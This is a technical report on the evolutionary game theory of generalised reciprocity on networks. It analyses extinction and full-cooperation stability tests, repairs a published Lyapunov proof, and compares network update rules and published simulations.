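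In the replicator equation, a rare cooperator's disadvantage stays the same size however rare cooperation becomes. Here, a player who helps 1% of the time pays only 1% of the cost of always helping, so the pressure to stop helping fades as cooperation does. To leading order,

dx_i/dt ≈ x_i Σ_j Q_ij x_j,

which is quadratic in the cooperation levels.

This makes extinction slow. In the request model on a regular network where everyone starts at the same level x_0, the payoff is (b - c)x, and the solution for small x is

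x(t) ≈ x_0/[1 + (c - b)x_0 t].

When b = 0.9, c = 1 and cooperation starts at 1%, it takes about 1,000 units of time to halve and another 2,000 to halve again. It declines in proportion to 1/t, as in the earlier game with P = S.

### Where the published proof fails

Stojkoski and colleagues avoid the zero Jacobian by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the steady state, positive elsewhere and falls along every path nearby. They choose total cooperation, the sum of x_i over all players who are not fixed defectors. Near the all-defect state it changes at a rate of approximately

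Σ_i Σ_j x_i Q_ij x_j.

The proof needs this expression to be negative for every small disturbance. The paper infers this from Q's largest eigenvalue being negative, which is valid if Q is symmetric. In general, the sign of the expression depends on the eigenvalues of the average of Q and its transpose, and that average can have a positive eigenvalue even if Q has none.

Some games give a symmetric Q. In the donation game with summed payoffs, for example, Q_ij = b for every pair of neighbours, so the original proof works. The proof fails in the request model on a star network, where five leaves are connected only to a hub.

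All five leaves ask the hub every round, so z = 5 for the hub, while each leaf receives the hub's request only one round in five and has z = 0.2. Take c = 1 and b = 0.9, and write h for the hub's cooperation level and l for the common level of the leaves. The payoffs are

0.9l - 5h for the hub and 0.9h - 0.2l for each leaf.

The largest eigenvalue of Q is about -0.037, so the test predicts extinction. Total cooperation, h + 5l, changes at a rate of approximately

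5.4hl - 5h² - l².

If the leaves cooperate 2.7 times as much as the hub, this equals +2.29h², so total cooperation rises. It rises whenever the leaves' level is between about 1.2 and 4.2 times the hub's. The table shows a numerical solution of the full equation from such a start.

| | Start | After 28 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's level | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| Each leaf's level | 2.70% | 2.82% |
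| Sum of all six levels | 14.5% | 14.75% |
| Sum with the hub counted five times | 18.5% | 17.4% |

At first the hub loses by helping and the leaves gain. The five leaves' small increases in cooperation outweigh the hub's decline, and the total peaks at about the time shown. By then the hub helps so little that the leaves soon start losing too, and cooperation fades everywhere, although the leaves are still at about 0.3% after 10,000 time units. On this star, the published argument covers only values of b/c below about 0.75, but cooperation dies out for every value below 1.

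Here b is smaller than c, so helping is wasteful and there is no dilemma. But the proof also fails when there is a dilemma. If one of the five leaves is a fixed defector, cooperation dies out for b/c up to about 1.12, but at b/c = 1.1 total cooperation among the other players can rise at first.

Utkovski and colleagues give a simpler argument for the case without fixed defectors. The players' payoffs sum to (b - c)Σ z_i x_i. If b < c and anyone cooperates, this sum is negative, so at least one player has a negative payoff. A player whose payoff stays negative cooperates less and less, so no steady state can contain cooperation. This proves that zero cooperation is the only possible steady state, but not that the system reaches it.

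### A proof with the right weights

The last row of the table suggests repairing the test by giving some players more weight than others. The derivation below is not in the 2018 paper. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity on complex networks* (Stojkoski, 2020) restates the test unchanged.

Because the off-diagonal entries of Q are non-negative, Q is what control theorists call a Metzler matrix. Duan, Jafarpour and Bullo (2019), in *Graph-Theoretic Stability Conditions for Metzler Matrices and Monotone Systems*, list several known conditions that are each equivalent to all eigenvalues of such a matrix having negative real parts. One is that there are positive weights w_i for which

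Σ_i Σ_j w_i x_i Q_ij x_j

is negative for every x other than zero. Now replace total cooperation with the weighted total Σ w_i x_i. Its rate of change is the expression above plus terms of third order, which are negligible close enough to zero. The weighted total therefore falls along every path near the all-defect state, and the state is locally stable whether or not Q is symmetric.

Aleksandrov and Mason (2017), in *Diagonal stability of a class of discrete-time positive switched systems with delay*, show how to compute the weights. They choose positive numbers u_i such that multiplying each row i of Q by u_i leaves every column with a negative sum. They then choose positive numbers v_j such that multiplying each column j of Q by v_j leaves every row with a negative sum. The weights are w_i = u_i/v_i.

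On the star, all u_i can be 1, because the column sums are already negative: -0.5 for the hub and -0.02 for each leaf. Setting v to 1 for the hub and 5 for each leaf makes the row sums -0.5 and -0.1. The hub's weight is then five times a leaf's. To leading order, the weighted total 5h + 5l changes at the rate

-(5h - l)² - hl,

which is never positive. The choice v_i = 1/k_i works in the request model on any network without fixed defectors if b < c, so the right quantity to follow there is cooperation weighted by degree.

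Such weights go back to Vito Volterra's work in the 1930s. *Stability of Ecological Systems (2023)* notes that they are often called Volterra multipliers and applies them to models of interacting species. To leading order, cooperation levels near zero follow the same equations as species whose own growth rates are zero and which affect one another only through encounters.

#### From local to global stability

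If payoffs are linear in the cooperation levels, a small change to the weighted total gives a much stronger result. Let

V = -Σ w_i log(1 - x_i).

V is zero when everyone defects and grows without limit as any player approaches full cooperation. Differentiating -log(1 - x_i) produces a factor 1/(1 - x_i), which cancels the factor 1 - x_i in the differential equation. This leaves

dV/dt = Σ_i Σ_j w_i x_i Q_ij x_j,

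with no approximation. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at zero, so V falls from any starting point in the interior until all cooperation has disappeared. The all-defect state is globally stable. The argument also works if payoffs are concave, as they are when extra help brings diminishing benefits, because actual payoffs then never exceed their linear approximation at zero.

With increasing returns, the conclusion can be false. Suppose three players are all neighbours, one a fixed defector and the other two reciprocators. Each reciprocator gives up x_i of its payoff to give each of the other players 0.6x_i + 0.9x_i². This meets both conditions for a dilemma. The eigenvalues of Q are -0.4 and -1.6, so the test predicts extinction. But if the two reciprocators cooperate equally, each earns -0.4x + 0.9x², which is positive when x is above 4/9. Their cooperation falls to zero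 if they start at 40%, but rises to 100% if they start at 50%.

This contradicts the paper's claim that the dynamics always have a unique attractor. The uniqueness argument relies on each payoff function being quasiconcave, so that mixing two states in which a player breaks even never gives one in which that player loses. Increasing returns violate this condition. The test therefore reliably shows whether small amounts of cooperation die out, but with increasing returns, we need a separate argument to show that large amounts die out too.

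#### What a positive eigenvalue implies

The 2018 paper presents the test only as a sufficient condition for extinction, but the sign of the eigenvalue is informative in both directions. Suppose the largest eigenvalue λ is positive and the reciprocators form a connected network. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, there are positive numbers u_i with Σ_i u_i Q_ij = λu_j for every j. If payoffs are linear, the weighted sum of accumulated payoffs, Σ u_i Y_i, changes in each round by

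λ Σ u_i x_i,

which is positive. Extinction would require every Y_i to fall without limit, and that is impossible while their weighted sum keeps rising. Cooperation therefore survives, however little of it there is at the start. This argument works round by round, so it does not depend on the differential equation. With nonlinear payoffs, the same calculation holds close to zero, which is enough to rule out extinction from any interior start.

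If fixed defectors cut the network into separate pieces, the argument applies to each piece. A positive largest eigenvalue then guarantees that cooperation survives in at least one of them. The test is inconclusive only when the largest eigenvalue is exactly zero.

### The same condition in a problem about public goods

The eigenvalue also has an economic meaning. In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2018) consider agents such as towns that can each cut pollution at a cost to themselves and to the benefit of others. No agent gains from its own effort, so agents acting alone contribute nothing. They ask whether an agreement could improve on this outcome.

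Elliott and Golub build a benefits matrix B by dividing each agent's marginal benefit from another agent's effort by the marginal cost of its own effort. In this report's notation, B_ij = Q_ij/(-Q_ii) when i and j differ, and the diagonal entries are zero. The spectral radius of B is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. Elliott and Golub prove that contributing nothing is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change can help anyone without hurting someone else, if and only if the spectral radius is at most 1.

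This is the extinction test in another form. Q has only negative eigenvalues if some positive numbers v_i make every entry of Qv negative. After dividing row i by -Q_ii, this means that every entry of Bv must be smaller than the matching entry of v, which is possible exactly when the spectral radius of B is below 1. So, apart from the borderline case, a little generalised reciprocity survives exactly when some pattern of small contributions would benefit all the reciprocators.

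On the star, a leaf values the hub's help at 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times the leaf's own cost, while the hub values each leaf's help at 0.18/5 = 0.036 times the hub's own cost. The product of these two ratios, summed over the five leaves, is 0.81 for help going from the hub to the leaves and back. The spectral radius is the square root of this, 0.9, which equals b/c.

Small contributions can make everyone better off only if help comes back to the giver. Elliott and Golub explain their result by letting one agent contribute more, and those who benefit then "pass forward" part of their gain. They show that the spectral radius depends on cycles in the network of benefits, and call a player essential if removing that player lowers the spectral radius from above 1 to below 1. Turning a player into a fixed defector has the same effect on the extinction test because it deletes that player's row and column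 from Q.

If the hub of the star is a fixed defector, cooperation dies out however large b is. With b = 10c, a leaf's full cooperation would lower its own payoff by 0.2c per round and raise the hub's by 2c, greatly increasing the total. The leaves still stop cooperating because the hub gives nothing back.

The essential player need not be the most generous. In an example from Elliott and Golub, player 1 values player 3's effort at 7 times its own cost, and player 2 values the efforts of players 1 and 3 at 5 and 6 times its own cost. Player 4 exchanges benefits of only 0.5 with each of the others, but it is the only essential player because every cycle passes through it. Suppose these four followed generalised reciprocity with linear payoffs and player 4 became a fixed defector. Player 3 would then receive no help and would gradually stop cooperating, followed by player 1 and then player 2.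 After a long time t, the cooperation levels of players 3, 1 and 2 would be about 1/t, 8/t and 47/t.

Elliott and Golub's agents are self-interested and need to negotiate to get from zero to a better outcome. Reciprocators pass gains forward automatically, because the update rule makes them more helpful whenever they make a net gain. Utkovski and colleagues' model assumes this disposition instead of explaining it, as with self-regulation in the previous section. They state that they presume evolution has already produced the rule, and they do not let it compete with other strategies.

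Some evidence suggests that it would not do well in such a competition. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, simulated well-mixed populations in which players mostly imitate successful strategies. When players could use only direct reciprocity, in which they respond to how a particular partner has treated them, frequent interactions led to a predominantly cooperative population. Defection continued to dominate when players could use only generalised reciprocity, partly because a player's help mostly benefits strangers, who may never pass it back. In larger populations, fewer generalised-reciprocity strategies make it worthwhile for an individual to cooperate. These simulations had no network, so they don't show whether the short cycles of a sparse network would help the rule to spread.

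## The full-cooperation test: the worst-placed player decides

When the extinction test fails, some cooperation survives, but it may be only partial. Full cooperation is a stronger requirement but easier to test, because linearisation works at the all-cooperate state, whereas it gave only zeros at the all-defect state. We calculate what each player earns when everyone who is free to change cooperates fully, and check that the lowest of these payoffs is positive.

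### The Jacobian at full cooperation

At the all-cooperate state, every player except the fixed defectors has x_i = 1. The factor x_i(1 - x_i) then removes all the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian from the previous section. Only the diagonal terms (1 - 2x_i)y_i remain, so the eigenvalues are

-y_i = -(b_i - c_i),

where b_i and c_i are player i's total benefit and cost at that state. Stojkoski and colleagues conclude that full cooperation is locally stable if b_i/c_i exceeds 1 for every player who is not a fixed defector. If the ratio is below 1 for even one of them, that player's eigenvalue is positive and the state is unstable, however well the others are doing.

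In a two-player game with P = 0 and summed payoffs, a player with q cooperating neighbours and d fixed defecting neighbours has the eigenvalue -(qR + dS), which must be negative for full cooperation to be stable. In the donation game, this requires b/c > k_i/q, where k_i = q + d is the player's number of neighbours. In a snowdrift game, R and S are both positive, so full cooperation is stable on every network, wherever the fixed defectors are.

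The differential equation assumes small steps, but the original round-by-round rule gives the same condition. Suppose x_i follows a logistic curve with steepness κ and midpoint ω. Then

(1 - x_i)/x_i = e^(-κ(Y_i - ω)).

A round adds y_i to Y_i, which multiplies this ratio by exactly e^(-κy_i). Near full cooperation, the ratio is almost equal to the distance 1 - x_i, so each round multiplies that distance by about e^(-κy_i). Any positive payoff gives a factor between 0 and 1, and a larger payoff or a steeper curve only speeds up the return. The first-order approximation would multiply the distance by 1 - κy_i. With κy_i = 3, it would put the player on the far side of full cooperation at twice the original distance, whereas the true rule removes 95% of it.

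The published proof extends the result to other increasing curves by assuming they approach 1 in the same way as the logistic curve. If a curve's distance from 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/Y, for example, the eigenvalue is zero and the linear test is inconclusive. The state is still stable, because a player who earns a positive payoff every round accumulates payoff without limit.

The assumption that past payoffs never fade matters more. Utkovski and colleagues also consider players who multiply their old total by some r below 1 each round. The total then settles at y_i/(1 - r), which is finite, so x_i stays strictly between 0 and 1 and neither uniform state is a steady state. Full cooperation may change very little. With r = 0.9, κ = 1, ω = 0 and a steady payoff of 0.6, a player cooperates 99.75% of the time. The change to full defection is large, since a player who earns nothing cooperates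 half the time. Some players may even keep cooperating at a loss, which cannot happen in a steady state with permanent memory.

### From local to global stability

If payoffs are linear or concave in the cooperation levels, passing the local test also guarantees global stability. Let m be the level of the least cooperative player who is free to change. Nobody loses from another player's cooperation, so this player earns at least as much as it would if everyone free to change were at m. That payoff is at least m times the player's payoff at full cooperation. If every player's payoff at full cooperation is positive, m keeps rising until it reaches 1.

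Utkovski and colleagues showed for the request model that when full cooperation passes the test, it is the only steady state with cooperation. The argument about the lowest level also shows that the players reach full cooperation under the differential equation. This argument fails with increasing returns. In the earlier example of two reciprocators and a fixed defector, each reciprocator earns 0.5 at full cooperation, so full cooperation passes the test even though cooperation dies out when it starts at 40%.

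With linear payoffs, both tests use the payoff Jacobian Q. A player's payoff at full cooperation is the sum of that player's row in Q, so full cooperation requires the smallest row sum to be positive. Survival of cooperation requires the largest eigenvalue to be positive. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is never below its smallest row sum, so the threshold for full cooperation cannot be lower than the survival threshold, but it can be much higher.

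### Stable without being a Nash equilibrium

Full cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in these games, because the model's first dilemma condition ensures that a player would earn more by cooperating slightly less while the others still cooperated fully. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and three neighbours each, everyone earns 6 at full cooperation, and a lone defector would earn 9. Under the node-level replicator equation, the eigenvalue is +3, the gain from switching, so full cooperation is unstable. Under generalised reciprocity, the eigenvalue is -6, the negative of the player's payoff, because players respond to what they earn and never compare it with what they could earn by defecting.

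*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* also models players who judge payoffs by their level, but it finds a stricter condition. Its players learn by comparing their payoffs with an aspiration, and networks support cooperation only if b/c is large relative to a player's degree. Under generalised reciprocity, any positive payoff is good enough, and in the donation game without fixed defectors, b > c suffices for any degrees.

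Stability in this sense means that reciprocators recover from small lapses, but they may still lose to defectors. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, let reciprocators compete with defectors in an infinite well-mixed population where a fixed fraction h of the reciprocators feel grateful enough to help. When a share x of the population reciprocates, reciprocators earn hbx - hc on average, while defectors earn hbx. Defectors earn hc more however large b is, so they take over except for the few reciprocators that mutation keeps supplying. Adding a third type, who help only people with a good reputation, can allow all three to coexist.

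Repeated encounters can change this result. Pal and colleagues find that a population using generalised reciprocity can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, but only if players expect to interact with the same partner enough times, a condition the stability test does not include.

### A ring with one defector

Four players stand in a ring, and one of them is a fixed defector. Each of the others earns b times the sum of its neighbours' levels, minus 2c times its own. Let u be the level of the defector's two neighbours and v the level of the player opposite. The payoffs are

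bv - 2cu for each neighbour of the defector, and 2bu - 2cv for the opposite player.

The largest eigenvalue of Q is √2 b - 2c, so cooperation dies out if b/c is below √2, or about 1.414. At full cooperation, the player opposite the defector earns 2b - 2c, but the defector's neighbours earn only b - 2c. Full cooperation therefore requires b/c above 2, twice the ratio that the opposite player needs.

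| b/c | Defector's neighbours | Opposite player |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.42 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

At b = 1.6 and c = 1, the eigenvalues at full cooperation are +0.4 for each of the defector's neighbours and -1.2 for the opposite player. The neighbours reduce their cooperation u to 0.8, where their payoff, 1.6 - 2u, reaches zero. The opposite player still earns 0.56, so it has no reason to reduce its own cooperation.

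Cooperation jumps as b/c passes the lower threshold. Just below it, all three players end at 0, and just above it, they end at about 0.71, 1 and 0.71. The jump happens because payoffs are linear. If a small pattern of cooperation gives everyone a positive payoff, so does a scaled-up version of it, so cooperation grows until some player reaches 1. Exactly at the threshold, every state with v = √2 u is a steady state, and these states form a line from zero to the state reached just above the threshold.

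The jump can be hard to see in a simulation because growth near the threshold is very slow. At b/c = 1.42 with c = 1 and κ = 1, players who start at 1% cooperation take more than 10,000 units of time to reach 10%. A shorter run would look like extinction.

Large steps are harmless at full cooperation but can matter at these partly cooperative states. With b = 1.6 and c = 1, a neighbour's small deviation from 0.8 is multiplied by 1 - 0.32κ each round. If κ is above 6.25, this factor is below -1, so the neighbours swing around 0.8 instead of settling there. Stojkoski and colleagues' claim that the dynamics have a unique attractor therefore needs a limit on step size as well as on increasing returns.

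### The star and the order of requests

In the request model, a star with a hub and five leaves has no fixed defectors, so its threshold for survival is b/c = 1. At full cooperation each leaf earns b - 0.2c and the hub earns b - 5c, so full cooperation requires b/c above 5 only because of the hub. At b/c = 2 the leaves cooperate fully and the hub settles at a cooperation level of 0.4, where it breaks even.

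When b/c is just above 1, the leaves have a cooperation level of 1 and the hub has a level of about 0.2. Average cooperation is then 87%, although full cooperation does not pass the stability test until b/c is five times as large. The test detects whether the last player has reached full cooperation, so it can be a poor guide to the overall level of cooperation.

For any network in the request model, Utkovski and colleagues give the condition b/c ≥ z_max, where z_max is the largest number of requests that any player expects per round. They call z_i the neighbourhood importance index. With fixed defectors, the condition becomes

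b/c ≥ the largest value of z_i k_i/q_i,

where q_i is the number of i's neighbours who are not fixed defectors. If all of a player's neighbours are fixed defectors, q_i is zero and no benefit is large enough.

Which player is worst placed depends on who starts the exchange. Suppose each player instead offers help to one random neighbour, giving up x_i so that the neighbour receives αx_i. At full cooperation every player gives up 1, but the hub receives help from all five leaves, while each leaf receives on average a fifth of the hub's help. The hub therefore earns 5α - 1 and each leaf earns 0.2α - 1. The threshold for α is again 5, but now the leaves determine it. At α = 2 the hub cooperates fully and each leaf settles at x_i = 0.4.

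### Simulations on random graphs

Stojkoski and colleagues tested both thresholds in their mixture of donations and public goods games, for a range of efficiencies α. They used random regular, Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert graphs with 100 players and a mean degree of 5, and averaged the results over 100 graphs of each kind. An Erdős-Rényi graph joins each pair of players with the same probability. A Barabási-Albert graph grows by adding new players, who are more likely to be linked to well-connected players, and this creates hubs.

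In this model a player earns αs_i - 1 at full cooperation, where s_i is the sum of the shares that player i receives of each contributor's contribution. The predicted threshold for full cooperation is therefore α = 1/s_min, where s_min is the smallest s_i among the players who are free to change. Without fixed defectors the average of s_i is 1, so only a network where all players have the same s_i can reach full cooperation as soon as α exceeds 1. Random regular graphs did so in the simulations. Some cooperation survived on all three kinds of graph whenever α was above 1, as the extinction test predicts.

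In the runs with fixed defectors, the defectors were the players with the highest ratio of k_i to z_i, which tend to be those whose neighbours are themselves well connected. The ranking of the graphs depended on the threshold and on the type of game:

| Threshold | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Every mixture tested | Erdős-Rényi lowest, then random regular, then Barabási-Albert |
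| Full cooperation | Donations only | Random regular lowest, then Erdős-Rényi, then Barabási-Albert |
| Full cooperation | Public goods included, about half defectors | Barabási-Albert performs best |
| Full cooperation | Public goods included, mostly defectors | Erdős-Rényi performs best |

The paper plots the predicted thresholds with the simulated ones but does not measure the gap between them. For linear payoffs the thresholds follow from the equations, so a gap would have to come from random payoffs, from averaging over graphs, or from runs that stopped too early. The simulations are more useful for comparing graphs than for testing the theory.

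The last two rows also need some caution, because part of each contribution in a public goods game returns to the contributor. On a random regular graph with five neighbours each and public goods rounds only, a contributor recovers α/6 of the contribution on average. Once α is above 6, contributors get back more than they put in and no longer face a dilemma. Stojkoski and colleagues attribute the other two graphs' advantage when there are many defectors to some of their players passing this point at a lower α.

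Utkovski and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking for survival. They used the request model on graphs with 100 players and a mean degree of 8, placed the defectors at random, and counted the graphs on which no player with a positive payoff cooperated fully. With linear payoffs, these are the graphs on which cooperation went extinct, because at least one such player exists whenever the largest eigenvalue of Q is positive. Barabási-Albert graphs had the fewest extinctions, followed by Erdős-Rényi graphs, and regular graphs were among those with the most. The two studies differ in both the placement of the defectors and the direction of the exchange, so we cannot tell from them which difference reversed the ranking.

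When there are no defectors and b/c is only slightly above 1, Barabási-Albert graphs have more full cooperators than Erdős-Rényi graphs in the request model, but fewer in the donation model. The star graph suggests an explanation. In the request model, hubs carry the burden of requests, so many other players have a light one, whereas in the donation model hubs collect the benefits and many other players get too little.

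### Several kinds of relationship

People may lend money to some neighbours and give medical advice to others. *The Role of Multiplex Network Structure in Cooperation through Generalized Reciprocity* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2018) represents each kind of relationship as a layer of the network. In each round, a player enters one layer at random and asks a neighbour there for help, but the neighbour can respond only if it has entered the same layer. A player's cooperation level is the same in every layer.

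If b and c are the same everywhere, full cooperation requires b/c ≥ Z_max, the largest value of a combined index Z_i. This index is the expected number of requests that player i receives, divided by the expected number of its own requests for which the neighbour is present. Suppose six players form a star in each of two layers and spend half their time in each. If the same player is the hub in both, Z_max is 5, as in a single star. If the hubs are different players, each hub has an index of 5 in one layer and 0.2 in the other, and Z_max falls to 2.6. In the paper's simulations on Barabási-Albert layers, the threshold for full cooperation was likewise lower when the hubs of one layer were not the hubs of the other.

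Cooperation in one layer can sustain cooperation in another with different benefits and costs. If both layers are regular networks and players divide their time equally, cooperation survives when b_1 + b_2 > c_1 + c_2. Players may therefore keep helping in a layer where the cost of helping exceeds the benefit, because they earn enough in the other. Someone who observed only the layer with the loss would conclude that the extinction test had failed.

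The paper also lets players favour the layer where they have accumulated more payoff. Z_max can then no longer be used as a prediction, because it depends on which layers the players end up in. This adaptive choice raised cooperation when benefits were low, but sometimes reduced the number of full cooperators when benefits were high, because players followed their cooperative neighbours into layers where they themselves received many requests.

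In simulations on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, with four kinds of relationship between households, adaptive choice produced the most full cooperators and the single layers the fewest. Because the cooperation was simulated, these results are evidence about the shape of village networks, not about how villagers behave.

### Fluctuating environments

The threshold changes form when payoffs multiply a player's resources instead of adding to them. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original amount, so fluctuations reduce long-run growth even if gains and losses average out. If resources grow at an average rate μ with noise of variance σ², a player alone has a long-run growth rate of μ - σ²/2. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015) models players who pool their resources after each period of growth and share them equally. With N identical players, pooling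 reduces the σ²/2 term to σ²/(2N).

On a network, players share through local pools and some end up richer than others. Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion*, derive a long-run growth rate of

μ - σ²⟨v²⟩/(2N),

where v_i is player i's resources relative to the average and ⟨v²⟩ is the mean of the squares. This mean stays below N unless one player holds everything, so identical players on any connected network grow faster by pooling than alone.

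When players differ, they may not all benefit from cooperating. According to *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues, 2019), full cooperation is evolutionarily stable if and only if the growth rate under full pooling exceeds the highest growth rate any player could achieve alone. The deciding player here is the one who would do best alone. Unlike the sign of a payoff, this test compares cooperating with defecting.

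Suppose two players both have μ = 0.05, with variances of 0.02 and 0.05. Alone, the steadier player grows at 0.04 and the other at 0.025. Together they grow at 0.04125, so both gain by pooling. If the second variance is 0.07, the joint rate falls to 0.03875 and the steadier player does better alone. With equal μ, pooling is stable as long as the larger variance is less than three times the smaller. Free-riding does not help in the long run, because a partner who keeps putting everything into a pool of two gets only half of it back each round and soon has little left to share.

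Defectors drain larger pools in the same way. In the paper's well-mixed example with 12 players, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.3, cooperation is worthwhile for the others only if they make up more than 91% of the population, which allows one defector but not two.

The paper then gives the players a version of generalised reciprocity in which they cooperate more if they are growing faster than they would alone. Suppose one player's lone growth rate is higher than both the full-pooling rate and everyone else's lone rate, so that full cooperation fails its test. If players adjust slowly enough and their growth rates settle, everyone except that player still eventually cooperates fully, and all players grow at the strongest player's lone rate. The strongest player's contributions shrink as a share of its resources, but more slowly than exponentially, so the little it shares is enough to raise the others'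 growth rates to its own. When players adjusted quickly, their cooperation levels differed between simulations and showed no sign of settling.

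## Players who copy neighbours on regular graphs

Under generalised reciprocity, players respond to their own earnings, but in many other network models they copy successful neighbours or are replaced by those neighbours' offspring. In the donation game, this can make the stability tests depend on the benefit b again, because a cooperator whose neighbours also cooperate may earn more than a nearby defector. Whether it does depends on the update rule, which determines which players compete with each other.

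### Three update rules

*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) compares three rules for updating strategies on a regular graph where every player has k neighbours. One player updates at a time. A player's fitness is 1 - w + w × payoff, where payoff is the total from all k games. The strength of selection, w, is how much the game affects reproduction compared with everything else.

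Under birth-death updating, one player from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies first, and its neighbours compete for the empty site with probabilities proportional to their fitness. Under imitation updating, a random player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Under pairwise comparison, a random player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff advantage. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's analysis, this rule gives the same results as birth-death updating.

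### Pair approximation and weak selection

An exact model would have to track every player's strategy. Ohtsuki and Nowak reduce it in two steps to a single equation for x, the share of cooperators.

The first is to assume weak selection, with w close to zero. Changes of strategy are then mostly random, with a slight bias from the game. Random copying still produces clusters, because a copy always sits next to its original. These clusters form quickly, while x changes only at a rate proportional to w. We can therefore calculate the clustering as if x were fixed, then use it to calculate how x changes.

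The second step is pair approximation, which follows pairs of neighbours and ignores longer-range correlations. It assumes that the chance of a player's neighbour being a cooperator depends on that player's own strategy, but not on the strategies of its other neighbours. Let q(C|C) be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q(C|D) the same chance for a neighbour of a defector. They settle at

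q(C|C) = [(k - 2)x + 1]/(k - 1),

q(C|D) = (k - 2)x/(k - 1).

When every player has k neighbours, the average fraction of cooperators is higher among a cooperator's neighbours than among a defector's by 1/(k - 1), however many cooperators there are. With k = 4 and extremely rare cooperators, an average of one in three of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperates, compared with almost none in a well-mixed population.

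### Who competes with whom

These two probabilities are enough to derive the death-birth condition for the donation game. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are both next to an empty site. The player who died gave both of them the same benefit, or gave neither anything. Each has k - 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average

(k - 1) × 1/(k - 1) = 1

more cooperator among them. It therefore receives b more than the defector, and it pays kc because it helps all of its neighbours. Its advantage is b - kc, so cooperation spreads if b/c > k.

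Birth-death updating has no such condition. The share of cooperators changes only when an offspring crosses a link between a cooperator and a defector, so the rivals are now neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector among its other k - 1 neighbours, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, and the cooperator earns kc less because it bears the cost of helping. Full defection remains stable however large b is.

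Imitation is a mixture of the two. The neighbours of the player who is reconsidering compete with one another, and they also compete with that player. If we weight each contest by its chance of changing the outcome, k in every k + 2 contests are between players two steps apart and the other 2 are between neighbours. The cooperator's average advantage is

[k(b - kc) + 2(-kc)]/(k + 2),

which is positive if b/c > k + 2.

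The table gives the growth rate of rare cooperators in Ohtsuki and Nowak's equations, which is the eigenvalue at the all-defect state. The equations omit a constant factor that differs between the rules, so only the signs can be compared between rows.

| Rule | Growth rate of rare cooperators | k = 4, b = 3c | k = 4, b = 5c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | -kc/(k - 2) | -2c | -2c | none |
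| Death-birth | k(b - kc)/[(k + 1)(k - 2)] | -0.4c | +0.4c | b/c = k |
| Imitation | k[b - (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k - 2)] | -0.86c | -0.29c | b/c = k + 2 |

None of the rates in the table depends on x. Since dx/dt is x(1 - x) times the rate, the eigenvalue is the rate itself at full defection and its negative at full cooperation. Under death-birth updating with k = 4 and b = 3c, the eigenvalue is -0.4c at full defection and +0.4c at full cooperation, so only full defection is stable. At b = 5c the signs are reversed and only full cooperation is stable. The two states exchange stability at b/c = 4. Whichever state is stable is also globally stable, because x moves in the same direction from every mixed starting point.

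The change can be very slow. With the constant factor restored, rare cooperators under death-birth updating grow at the rate

w(b - kc)(k - 2)/(k - 1),

if each player faces replacement once per unit of time on average. For k = 4, c = 1, b = 5 and w = 0.01, this is 0.67% per unit of time, so their number takes about 100 units to double.

### The correction to the payoff matrix

Ohtsuki and Nowak's result covers any game between two players, with any number of strategies. Let a_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. Under death-birth updating, the average frequencies follow the ordinary replicator equation with a_ij replaced by a_ij + h_ij, where

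h_ij = [(k + 1)a_ii + a_ij - a_ji - (k + 1)a_jj]/[(k + 1)(k - 2)].

The terms a_ii and a_jj have the larger weight, k + 1, because clustered players mostly meet others with the same strategy. The other two terms are the payoffs the two strategies earn against each other. As k grows, the correction vanishes and the equation reduces to the well-mixed one. The formula requires k > 2, and Ohtsuki and Nowak treat rings, where k = 2, separately.

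With only cooperation and defection, the correction is a single number:

h = [(k + 1)R + S - T - (k + 1)P]/[(k + 1)(k - 2)].

It leaves R and P unchanged, adds h to S and subtracts h from T. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[(sigma_C + sigma_D)x - sigma_D + h].

The eigenvalue is h - sigma_D at full defection and -(sigma_C + h) at full cooperation. In the donation game with k = 4, h is 0.6c at b = 3c and 1.4c at b = 5c. Subtracting sigma_D = c gives the eigenvalues at full defection in the table, -0.4c and +0.4c.

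For the other two rules, only h changes. Under birth-death updating it is (R + S - T - P)/(k - 2), and under imitation it is

[(k + 3)R + 3S - 3T - (k + 3)P]/[(k + 3)(k - 2)].

### When the two thresholds separate

The correction h changes the advantage of cooperating by the same amount at every x. Full defection loses its stability when h rises above sigma_D, and full cooperation becomes stable when h rises above -sigma_C. These thresholds are equal only if sigma_C + sigma_D = 0, which means that a player gains the same amount by switching to defection against a cooperator as against a defector. This holds in the donation game, where both gains are c.

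Ohtsuki and Nowak give two prisoner's dilemmas in which they do not, both under death-birth updating with k = 3.

| R, S, T, P | h | Eigenvalue at all-defect | Eigenvalue at all-cooperate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 8, 1 | 2 | +1 | +1 | half the players cooperate |
| 15, 0, 16, 8 | 3 | -5 | -2 | cooperation wins if it starts above 5/7 |

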